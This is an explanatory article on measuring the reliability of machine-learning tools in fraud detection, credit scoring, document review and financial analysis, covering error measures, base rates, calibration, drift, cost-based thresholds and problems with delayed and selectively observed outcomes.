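# How reliable machine-learning tools are in fraud detection, credit decisions, document review and financial analysis

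## What the tools do and how their errors are counted

Machine-learning software finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Banks, payment companies, lenders, law firms and accountants use it for decisions they face in large numbers: whether to let a card payment through, whether to lend to an applicant, which documents to hand over in a lawsuit, what a contract or a set of accounts contains. All of these tools make mistakes, so judging whether one is dependable means finding out which mistakes it makes, how often, and who bears the consequences.

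Engineers define reliability fairly strictly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will run, and documented evidence. A seller who calls a fraud tool "99% accurate" has supplied at most part of the evidence.

### Four uses

A payment-fraud tool has to score each payment while the customer waits. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, sort its inputs into facts about the payment (time, amount, chip or contactless), the card and its holder (country, age, credit limit) and the merchant (type of shop, country). Developers usually add the card's recent history, since two payments in distant places at almost the same time are suspicious even if each looks ordinary alone. Stripe, which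 processes payments for online merchants, scores them from 0 to 99, according to its documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, its system blocks payments that score 75 or above and allows those from 65 to 74, although some merchants can send payments in the lower range to a person for review. Banks use the same technique to detect stolen or invented identities in applications for accounts and loans.

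When the tool misses a fraud, the customer, the bank or the merchant bears the loss, depending on the type of payment and the country. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* found that in 2024 payment users in the European Economic Area bore 38% of the losses from card fraud and around 85% of those from fraudulent credit transfers. A false alarm blocks an honest customer's payment, and the merchant loses the sale.

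A credit-scoring model typically uses an applicant's income, existing debts, repayment history and the terms of the loan to estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a set period. Many lenders convert this probability into points. The lender then approves the loan, refuses it, or changes the amount or the interest rate. Statisticians call the outcome a model is built to detect the "positive" case, which here is a default. The lender loses money when the model misses a default. A false positive harms an applicant who would have repaid, and who can rarely prove the error because nobody sees how a refused loan would have turned out.

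In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, which lawyers call responsive, and document review is the work of finding them. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites one case in which a party searched 322,524 electronic documents and handed over about 24,000, at a total cost of $791,700. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers mark some of the documents, and a program learns from their decisions and ranks or labels the rest. The documents it selects go to a human reviewer or straight to the opponent. A missed document deprives the requesting side of evidence and exposes the producing side to a dispute over whether its search was adequate. A false positive wastes reviewers' time and may give an opponent material it had no right to see.

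The newest of the four uses is legal and financial analysis. A user gives a language model a question together with contracts, court decisions or company accounts, and the model returns a summary, a clause, a figure or an answer with citations. Someone then relies on that output to give advice, sign a document or invest. The tool can leave out something important, such as a termination clause, or it can produce a hallucination, which is a statement that is false or that its cited source does not support. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court. Such errors harm the client first, and then anyone who relies on the client's decision.

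### Rules, classifiers and language models

Three kinds of software do this work, and they fail in different ways. A fixed rule is a condition that a person writes down. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the examples of blocking a card issued outside the merchant's country and sending to review any payment above 1,000 US dollars made with a prepaid card. A rule gives the same result every time and anyone can explain it, but it covers only what its author thought of.

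A supervised classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes, called labels. In the card data that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, investigators assigned the label "fraud" after speaking to the cardholder. The trained classifier gives each new case a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the business chooses the threshold at which it acts. *SAGE* (2026), a study of fraud detection, writes the decision as f(x) ≥ δ, where x is the facts of the payment, f(x) is the score and δ is the threshold. The business can change δ without retraining the classifier. Lowering it catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. In practice, businesses use rules and classifiers together, as with Stripe's default block at 75, a fixed rule applied to a classifier's score.

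A language model has learned from very large amounts of text, and its user instructs it in words. In Relativity's *aiR for Review*, a document-review product, the lawyer writes out the criteria for a relevant document, and the software sends them to the model with each document. The output is a category such as "responsive" or "marginal" instead of a fine-grained score. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) found only two workable cut-off points in this output, whereas a classifier ranks the documents and allows a cut-off at any of them. They developed competing classifiers and have an interest in the comparison, but this limit follows from the form of the output.

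When a tool outputs a category, an evaluator can mark it right or wrong, as with a classifier's decision. An essay-length answer about a contract is harder to mark because some of its statements may be right and others wrong, so the evaluator has to split it into separate claims before counting errors.

### The two-by-two table

Any tool that sorts cases into "flagged" and "not flagged" can apply either label correctly or incorrectly. For example, a bank might have 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a tool that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

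| | Truly fraudulent | Truly legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 800 (true positives) | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,790 |
| **Not flagged** | 200 (false negatives) | 989,010 (true negatives) | 989,210 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

All the common measures are ratios of cells in this table:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. In document review its name is richness.
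- Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the tool finds: 800 of 1,000, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the tool wrongly flags: 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 800 of 10,790, or 7.4%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool gets right: 989,810 of 1,000,000, or about 99%.

Recall is calculated down the column of fraudulent payments, and the false positive rate down the column of legitimate ones. Precision is calculated along the top row, which mixes the two groups. People often confuse these measures. A tool that catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of good payments raises about 12.5 false alarms here for every fraudulent payment it catches, because 1% of a very large group is far more than 80% of a very small one. A manager who hears only the two percentages may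 suppose that a flagged payment is probably fraudulent.

The 99% accuracy comes almost entirely from the 989,010 legitimate payments that the tool did not flag. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026), a study of digital banking in Bangladesh, gives this as its reason for not treating accuracy as the main measure.

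Lawyers use most of the same terms, with two differences. Ahmadia and colleagues gloss recall as "completeness" and precision as "accuracy", so a lawyer and a data scientist may mean different numbers when they call a review accurate. Reviewers also report elusion, which Relativity defines as the share of documents predicted non-relevant that are in fact relevant. In the payment example, the same ratio is 200 of 989,210, or 0.02%, even though the tool missed a fifth of the fraud.

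### The same tool at a different base rate

Now suppose 7% of the million cases are positive, which is plausible for a set of legal documents, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The tool finds 56,000 of 70,000 positives and wrongly flags 9,300 of 930,000 negatives. Precision rises from 7.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy falls slightly to 97.7%.

The general formula is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

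The calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by the recall divided by the false positive rate, whatever the odds were before. For this tool, that is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. Odds of 1 to 999 become 80 to 999, so the flagged case is still unlikely to be positive. Odds of 7 to 93 become 560 to 93, or about 6 to 1.

Actual payment fraud is usually rarer than in the example. The EBA and ECB counted about 17.06 million fraudulent payments in 2024 among 111.05 billion made with cards issued in the European Economic Area, a base rate of 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote card payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments in person. Test data can have very different rates. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a language-model system on 16,140 real transactions, of which 5.04% were fraudulent because the data included all the confirmed fraud but only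 a sample of the legitimate traffic. Sampling this way is common and sensible, but the resulting precision does not carry over to live payments. The table shows how the same imaginary tool (recall 80%, false positive rate 1%) would perform at each base rate.

| Cases | Base rate | Precision of the imaginary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments in person (EBA and ECB) | 0.003% | 0.24% |
| All card payments (EBA and ECB) | 0.015% | 1.2% |
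| Remote card payments (EBA and ECB) | 0.068% | 5.2% |
| Worked example | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Test sample in *SR-Fraud* | 5.04% | 81% |
| Document example | 7% | 86% |

The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in every row. That may not hold in real data, because a thief using a stolen card in a shop behaves differently from one using a stolen number online. A tool can have high precision even when the base rate is low. Cormack and Grossman point to tests from 2009 on 569,034 emails, where between 0.3% and 1.5% of the documents were responsive and technology-assisted reviews reached precision of 67% to 88%. Precision that high at such base rates requires a false positive rate below 1%. In the payment example, with recall unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08% for half the alerts to be correct.

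### Ranking and calibration

The two-by-two table describes a tool at one threshold. To judge the scores themselves, researchers most often quote the AUC, the "area under the curve" of recall plotted against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

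Each axis of that curve is a share within one group, so the AUC does not change with the base rate. This makes it convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to daily work. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), where the base rate is about 0.1%, treats the AUC as unreliable for operations because a model with a high value can still overwhelm investigators with false alarms. The study instead reports how much laundering a model catches when at least 90% of its alerts are right, and how many alerts it raises per 10,000 transactions. The bank's tool in the worked example would raise 108 alerts per 10,000. Another common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which falls when positives are rare.

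A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. Of the loans to which a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of default, about one in ten should default. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure calibration by sorting predictions into bands of similar confidence and averaging the gap between the stated confidence and the observed success rate.

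A model can have good ranking without good calibration, or the reverse. If every probability from a good credit model were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong. A model that gives every applicant the average default rate is right on average but cannot distinguish one applicant from another. A fraud team that works down a list from the top mainly needs good ranking, whereas a lender that sets interest rates from expected losses also needs good calibration. Many scores are not meant to be probabilities. Stripe's documentation, for example, assigns risk levels to its scores, so a merchant should not read 75 as a 75% chance of fraud.

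### Three kinds of distribution shift

All these measures describe performance on the data used to compute them. Distribution shift, or drift, is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is now used on. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in P(x), the mix of inputs x; in P(y), the base rate of the outcome y; and in P(y | x), the chance of the outcome given the inputs.

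**A shift in the inputs** changes the mix of cases a model receives, while the same facts still point to the same outcome. Lucas and Jurgovsky give the example of cardholders whose shopping changes with the seasons while fraudsters behave the same way. The model then has to process more cases of the kinds that were rare in its training data.

**A shift in the base rate** changes how common the outcome is without changing what positive or negative cases look like. A criminal group can cause one by buying a batch of stolen card numbers and using them in the familiar way. At a fixed threshold, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision changes. Calibration changes too, because P(y | x) can change when P(y) does, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Suppose a model built on a sample with 5% fraud correctly gives a certain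 type of payment a 50% probability of being fraudulent. In live traffic with 0.1% fraud, the correct probability for that type of payment is 1.9%.

**A shift in the relation between inputs and outcome** means that the same inputs no longer predict the same outcome. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the usual example in lending. After such a change, an applicant might be more likely to default than one with the same income and debts last year. This shift can do the most damage and is the hardest to detect, since applications may look the same as before and only new outcomes reveal the change.

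### Why one accuracy figure cannot establish reliability

Ranking tools by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) compared standard classifiers on a public fraud dataset, and the best one depended on the measure. LightGBM had the best AUC (0.949) and recall (84%), XGBoost had the best PR-AUC (0.696), and a random forest had the best accuracy (93.2%) and precision (30%) but a recall of 72%. Together, the random forest's figures imply that about 3.5% of cases were fraudulent. A program that flagged nothing would therefore have been more accurate than the random forest, at about 96.5%.

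Accuracy can also be misleading in document review. The law firm Redgrave compared two of Relativity's tools on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's judgements, the language-model tool had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision. The older trained classifier, combined with a team of junior lawyers, had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed the data, object that the two recall figures are not comparable, because in the classifier's process the junior lawyers also had to approve a document. But the figures are good enough to show the problem with accuracy. They imply about 831 correct decisions in 1,000 for the language model and 901 for the classifier with its reviewers, while a firm that handed over nothing would make 927.

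Whether a tool's answer counts as correct depends on who decides. In the Redgrave data, the junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the juniors had accepted. Cormack and Grossman regard disagreement on this scale as normal among competent reviewers. A review tool's accuracy figure therefore partly measures how closely its instructions match one person's idea of relevance. The figure also gives every error the same weight. A fraud detection tool can catch most frauds but miss the few large ones, so *SR-Fraud* reports the share of fraudulent money that a system blocks as well as ordinary recall.

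An average over many cases doesn't show how a tool behaves when someone runs it again or rewords a request. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, on two sets of tasks. They scored the models' consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes, ability to predict their own failures, and severity of failures. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The tasks were not legal or financial, so the size of the gap may differ in those fields, but the distinction still matters to buyers of contract-analysis tools. If a tool is right 90% of the time and always fails on indemnity clauses, a firm can send those clauses to a lawyer, but if it fails on a different tenth of the clauses each time, someone has to read them all.

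## Choosing error limits and decision thresholds

If a business can estimate even roughly what each kind of error costs, it can calculate the threshold at which its fraud model should stop a payment.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss if the business lets a fraud through, and C the cost of blocking an honest customer, including the lost sale and some chance that the customer leaves for good. On average, letting the payment through costs p × L and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

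p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (C + L).

If a missed fraud costs €200 and a wrong block costs €20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 220, or 9.1%. At that threshold the business blocks many payments that are probably honest, because one missed fraud costs as much as ten wrong blocks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a study of computer-security alerts, used the same ten-to-one ratio. At a 9.1% threshold, the measured cost was close to its minimum for both models.

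That study had calibrated its scores first. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that it depends heavily on accurate probabilities. Suppose a model's probabilities are all twice as high as they should be. A payment scored at 9.1% then has a true fraud probability of 4.5%. Blocking it costs about €19 on average and letting it through about €9, so blocking wastes about €10 per payment. If the probabilities are half what they should be, a payment scored just under 9.1% has a true fraud probability of about 18%. The business lets it through at an average cost of €36, when blocking it would have cost €16. The payments are still ranked correctly in both cases, so a business that knows about the error can correct for it by moving the threshold to 18.2% in the first case or 4.5% in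 the second.

A business can also find the threshold by trial. *SecureBank* (2025), a study of security in banking systems, tried every score in a validation set (cases held back from training) as a possible threshold and kept the one with the lowest total cost. It assigned a cost of 1 to each false alarm and 50 to each missed fraud. The best threshold produced 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a total cost of 684. This method works with uncalibrated scores, but it needs validation data with many fraud cases and the same share of fraud as live traffic. The *SecureBank* validation set had only 98 fraudulent cases, and each missed one added 50 to the total, so a handful of cases could have moved the threshold.

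Both methods depend on the prices assigned to errors, which are often guesses. *SecureBank* describes its own prices as an experimental assumption. If a wrong block costs €60 instead of the assumed €20, the threshold in the worked example rises from 9.1% to 23%. It is worth repeating the calculation with several plausible prices before choosing a threshold.

### Large and small orders

The loss from a missed fraud also depends on the size of the payment. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive a threshold that allows for this in a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to investigate. Their rule is to investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds

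(c + f + v × m) ÷ (v × (m + d) + f),

where v is the price of the order, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost to a fraud, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Take a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, an investigation cost of $5 and an annoyance cost of $10 (invented figures). The threshold is then 57% for a $20 order, 23% for a $100 order and 11% for a $1,000 order. Orders below about $5.56 are never worth investigating. However expensive the order, the threshold never falls below 10%. The authors wanted to avoid the simpler rule of multiplying price by probability, which would send nearly every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest customers.

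Their formula assumes that the company earns nothing on an honest order that it investigates. That fits a business whose customers cancel when their orders are delayed. If investigators clear honest orders and the sales go ahead, the same calculation without that assumption gives a threshold of about 1.6% for the $1,000 order.

### Counting errors or weighing them by money

A team that minimizes its number of errors treats L and C as equal, which puts the threshold at 50%. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) shows how much this can matter by comparing three thresholds for one model that predicted which of 1,409 telephone customers would leave. F1, in the table below, is a common measure that combines precision and recall. The numbers of wrong decisions are calculated from the study's precision and recall.

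| Threshold | Wrong decisions | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | about 285 | 0.57 | $311,496 |
| 0.38 (best F1) | about 302 | 0.63 | $213,283 |
| 0.04 (lowest cost) | about 681 | 0.52 | $59,300 |

The threshold with the lowest cost produces more than twice as many errors as the default. Nearly all of these errors are false alarms about customers who would have stayed, and a false alarm costs far less than losing a customer without warning.

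In payments, the size of the frauds has a similar effect. The EBA and ECB found that the average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, against €36 for all card payments, so fraud's share of the value of card payments (0.033%) was more than twice its share of their number. Fraudulent credit transfers were smaller than average, at €2,155 against €5,370 for all transfers. The number and value of frauds can also grow at different rates. In Ireland, the value rose by 27% in 2025 while the number rose only marginally, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). In the Netherlands, the number rose by 30% and the value by 22%, according to the Dutch central bank's *More fraud in payments in 2025*. An Irish bank that limited only the number of missed frauds might not have noticed the rise in value. It makes sense to set one limit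 on the number of honest customers blocked, since each of them has a grievance, and another on the amount of money lost to fraud.

### Approve, review or block

Most fraud teams can also pass doubtful cases to a person, which requires two thresholds. If a review costs R and always reaches the right answer, approving is cheaper than reviewing when p is below R ÷ L, and blocking is cheaper than reviewing when p is above 1 − R ÷ C. With the earlier prices and a review cost of €4, the business approves payments when p is below 2%, blocks them when p is above 80% and reviews the rest. As reviews become more expensive, the middle band shrinks from both ends. When a review costs a little over €18, the band closes at 9.1%, which is the threshold for a business with no reviewers. Real reviewers make mistakes and keep customers waiting, which also narrows the band.

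The 1,278 merchants surveyed for the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* manually screened an average of 21% of orders, down from 25% in 2024. Reviewers declined 18% of the orders they screened and approved the rest, so a merchant that had automatically blocked every order it sent to review would have lost many good sales.

If the evidence is good enough to let a tool act alone, each automatic action needs its own error limit. Suppose a tool approves 990,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and blocks 500, of which 200 are honest. Its overall error rate is 0.03%, but 40% of its blocks are wrong. The limit on blocking should therefore apply to the share of blocked payments that are honest, and the limit on approving to the fraud among approved payments, preferably measured in money. The error rate among blocked payments can also be used to check calibration.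 If the tool blocks only payments to which it gives a fraud probability above 80%, fewer than 20% of them should be honest, so a figure of 40% means that its probabilities are too high.

### What reviewers can clear

A review band is useful only if someone has time to work through it. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* estimates how many staff are needed to review alerts, using hypothetical transaction volumes. It assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, so one analyst clears 18 alerts a day. In one scenario, a machine-learning model set for high precision raises about 255 alerts a day, enough work for about 14 people. The fixed rules it would replace raise about 533,000 a day, which would take nearly 30,000 people to review, so a real team would look at only an arbitrary sample.

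Keeping the workload small means accepting low recall. The study states that the model misses most laundering and that the bank must find those cases through tips, information from other institutions and audits. A business that sets its threshold to fit its review capacity should know how much fraud it will miss.

A shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher review cost. Suppose the €4 review band produces more cases than the team can clear, and the workload fits only if the business treats a review as costing €10. The thresholds then move to 5% and 50%, so the tool approves and blocks more payments without review. But up to half of the payments blocked just above the 50% threshold would be honest, which may break the limit on wrong blocks. In that case the business has to hire more reviewers or accept more fraud. Butler and colleagues calculate a range of settings in advance,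 each with its number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation, and managers choose another setting when staffing changes.

### Wrongly declined payments

Good figures for false declines are scarce. The EBA and ECB collect figures on payments and fraud, but not on honest payments that were refused. The best recent evidence is probably the Merchant Risk Council survey, in which 65% of merchants put their false positive rate at between 2% and 10% of orders. These are merchants' own estimates, and there are reasons to doubt them. The same merchants say they reject an average of 5.2% of orders for suspected fraud. If 5% of all orders were false positives, almost every rejection would be a mistake, so some respondents may have given a share of their rejections or counted orders that they only queried. They also report that 3.5% of accepted orders turn out to be fraudulent, about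 fifty times the official European rate for remote card payments. The survey covers more countries, payment methods and perhaps kinds of abuse than the official rate, but the gap is still very large. The survey also doesn't separate the results of rules from those of machine learning, since most merchants use a mixture.

The report says that false positives "may also be on the rise", but a blog post from Visa Acceptance Solutions, which co-sponsored the survey, says that they "continue to rise" (*Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric*).

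Other figures measure the share of people affected rather than the share of payments. An older report by the research firm Javelin, described in Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*, found that about 15% of US cardholders had at least one payment wrongly declined in a year. It put the lost sales at $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), also from Javelin, put the share of consumers affected in 2017 at 6.7%. Shares this large can occur even when the error rate per payment is very low. For example, someone who makes 500 card payments a year, each with a 0.03% chance of being wrongly declined, has about a 14% chance of at least one wrongful decline.

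Estimates in money are weaker still. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), by the consultancy Datos Insights, puts the worldwide cost of false declines in 2025 at $213 billion. It also says that many cardholders use another card, in which case the first bank loses its fee but the shop keeps the sale. Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* repeats a payment company's claim that 11% of online transactions in the US are falsely declined. A survey reported by PYMNTS also gives 11% for US firms, but as the share of online payments that fail for any reason. It is unclear whether one number came from the other. A buyer should ask any vendor who quotes 11% what it measures.

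### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Traditionally, software uses fixed rules to raise alerts, and analysts dismiss or escalate each one. Vendors often say that 95% of these alerts are false positives. The *AML False Positive Report*, by the vendor Facctum, gives a range of 85% to 95% and attributes it only to "industry studies and regulatory discussions". *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats "above 95%" as an industry estimate for rule-based systems.

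The nearest thing to a count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, for which 19 large US banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is about 4% of alerts, so the 95% claim is close to the truth for these banks if "false positive" means an alert that led to no report. The figure is approximate, because one report can cover several alerts and the institute is the banks' own association, which lobbies for lighter reporting duties. A report also records only a suspicion, and at the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

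In pattern-based monitoring, roughly 70% to 95% of alerts are false positives and 2% to 10% become reports, according to a paper published by Swift, the bank messaging network. The paper describes the data as difficult to collate. The two ranges do not add up to 100% because an analyst can also refer an alert to the team that checks customers' backgrounds. EY (2018) surveyed banks and found that the share of alerts leading to reports had not improved since 2014.

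These figures mostly describe rule-based systems. The Bank Policy Institute did not ask which software raised the alerts, but machine learning was still uncommon years later. Banking Exchange's *Slow Advancement of AI Poses Risks to FinCrime Defense* describes a survey of 850 anti-money-laundering professionals in which only 18% had implemented it. Rules can do much better than the headline figure. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank's search for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move funds. The bank's existing rules produced alerts that were useful 61% of the time, and a machine-learning system raised this to over 89%. The system's developers reported this result after one month with three analysts.

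Results from test data need more caution. The best-known comparison in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* is between a model with 50% precision and rules with 5%. The test data were synthetic, and 20% of the accounts were suspicious. The model caught 60% of those and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. The study warns that precision would be lower in production. At the same error rates, it would be 5% if 1.3% of accounts were suspicious and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

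A promise of "60% fewer alerts" means little unless the buyer also knows how many suspicious cases the system would miss, since any bank can cut its alerts by raising a threshold. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a research review, cites a test at DNB Bank, a Norwegian commercial bank, in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

The savings per alert depend on how long the work takes, which is also disputed. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, estimates 1.98 hours per report. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) divided the total hours of the staff involved by the number of reports filed and got an average of 21.41 hours, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The higher figure is the better guide to what false alarms cost a bank because it includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a report.

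### Blocked customers and refused borrowers

The cost rule applies to loans as well. If a lender expects to earn €500 from a loan that is repaid and lose €5,000 on one that defaults, it should refuse applicants whose probability of default is above 9.1%. Payments differ from loans in how the bank can learn of its mistakes. A customer whose payment is wrongly blocked in a shop can ring the bank or confirm the purchase by text message. Some never call, so complaints undercount the errors, but a sudden rise in complaints is a useful warning.

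Complaints from refused borrowers cannot prove to a lender that it was wrong to refuse them. Suppose a credit model estimates every applicant's probability of default at twice its true value. The lender will turn away people with a true risk of 5%, who would have been profitable on average. It will also see few defaults among the loans it makes, so the model will look cautious and successful if the lender judges it by those defaults alone.

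## Checking the outcomes the model learned from

A business's records lack outcomes for the loans it refused, and the outcomes they do include can arrive late, be wrong, or measure something other than what the business wants to know. Developers use the same records to build a model and to test it, so a model can reproduce a fault in the records and still score well.

### Outcomes that arrive late

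A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks, and the bank then needs time to reverse it (a chargeback). In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for payments made in April and May 2026 at the payments company Ant International. Of the fraud reports and fraud chargebacks that had reached the company by late October, about 66% came within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. Any that arrived later would make the true delays slightly longer.

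A team that counts fraud 30 days after each payment therefore sees about two-thirds of it. If the true rate is a steady 0.10%, the newest figure will be 0.066%, which looks like an improvement on older months. The team can correct this by dividing by 0.66 if reports keep arriving at the same pace, but at Ant the share arriving within 30 days fell from 67% for April payments to 64% for May. Late labels also damage training, because a fraud that nobody has reported yet enters the data as a legitimate payment, and the model learns to treat the newest kinds of fraud as legitimate.

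Loan outcomes take longer to appear. A lender that defines default as 90 days overdue cannot record one in the first three months, and many borrowers run into trouble only in the second or third year. One remedy is to wait until the outcomes are known before testing the model. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, says that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses data from the American online lender LendingClub, keeps only loans from 2012 that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. Dropping unfinished loans is fairly safe when the loans are that old. Among recent loans, the finished ones are mostly early defaults and early repayments, which are not typical of the rest. A lender that waits 12 months for outcomes is also always testing its model on applicants from at least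 a year ago.

### Estimating performance without labels

Some monitoring software uses the model's own probabilities to estimate its performance before the outcomes are known. Suppose a model scores 100,000 payments and flags 100 of them, with an average fraud probability of 60%. If the model is calibrated, about 60 of the flagged payments are fraudulent. If the probabilities of the other 99,900 payments add up to 40, the model has probably missed about 40 frauds. The software then reports precision of 60% and recall of 60 out of 100, or 60%.

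Now suppose criminals learn to imitate ordinary payments, and 60 more frauds pass with scores near zero. The probabilities add up to nearly the same totals, so the software still reports 60% recall. Actual recall is 60 out of 160 frauds, or 37.5%.

Solozobov points out that the method is circular. It assumes that the model is still calibrated, but a change in the relation between inputs and outcome destroys calibration. The resulting estimates usually overstate the model's performance. He also used a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days, to test warning signs that need no labels. They detected every change he introduced in the mix of inputs, but missed a change in the relation between inputs and fraud when the mix stayed the same. His changes and delays were artificial, but the warning signs would also miss a real change of this kind, because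 nothing the software can observe would have changed.

Better calibration makes performance estimates only slightly more accurate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) shows that adjusting a model's overall confidence can leave it overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This matters for fraud, which is a rare class. Calibrating each class separately reduced the average error of the estimates by about an eighth, in tests that included image recognition.

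### Refused loans and blocked payments

Waiting does not show a lender whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, deals with cases like this, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Blocked payments are another example, since they never lead to a chargeback and the company rarely finds out whether they were fraudulent.

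Let x be the facts about an applicant in the lender's data, y = 1 a default and d = 1 a decision to lend. The lender needs P(y = 1 | x), the chance that any applicant with those facts would default. Its records show only P(y = 1 | x, d = 1), the chance among applicants who got a loan. The two are related by

P(y = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x, d = 1) × P(d = 1 | x) + P(y = 1 | x, d = 0) × P(d = 0 | x).

The records don't show P(y = 1 | x, d = 0), the default rate among refused applicants with data x. If the lender decided using only x, this rate is the same as for accepted applicants with the same x, and statisticians call the outcomes "missing at random". The assumption fails if the person deciding also used information that affects repayment but isn't in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse applicants with a court judgment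 for debt even when the model's score is good. If the lender refused everyone with a certain x, there are no outcomes for such people, and the model has to extrapolate.

A lender might have 1,000 applicants. The model's data include each applicant's income but not the bank statements that the loan officers read. The officers make 700 loans, lending to everyone with a high income but to people with low incomes only if they have savings. The model learns from those 700 loans.

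| Applicants | Number | Loans made | True default rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 600 | 600 | 2% | 2% |
| Low income, savings | 100 | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| Low income, no savings | 300 | 0 | 30% | 5% |

On the 700 loans, the model is perfectly calibrated and correctly ranks low-income applicants as riskier. Loans the same officers approve next year would confirm both findings. But the true default rate among all low-income applicants is 25% × 5% + 75% × 30%, or 23.75%. If the lender replaces its officers with the model, and still gains €500 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default, every predicted default rate is below the 9.1% threshold, so the lender approves all 1,000 applicants. The predictions imply 32 defaults, but 107 occur, and an annual profit of €256,500 becomes a loss of €88,500.

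The lender could not have detected this from its records, which are consistent with any default rate among low-income applicants from 1.25% (if all the refused ones would have repaid) to 76.25% (if none would have). Real data can be even less informative. The LendingClub data in *Hidden Tails* contain 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 refused applications. If LendingClub had lent to everyone, the default rate could, without further assumptions, have been anywhere from 2% to 89%. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) similarly concludes that selected data alone cannot determine a model's average error.

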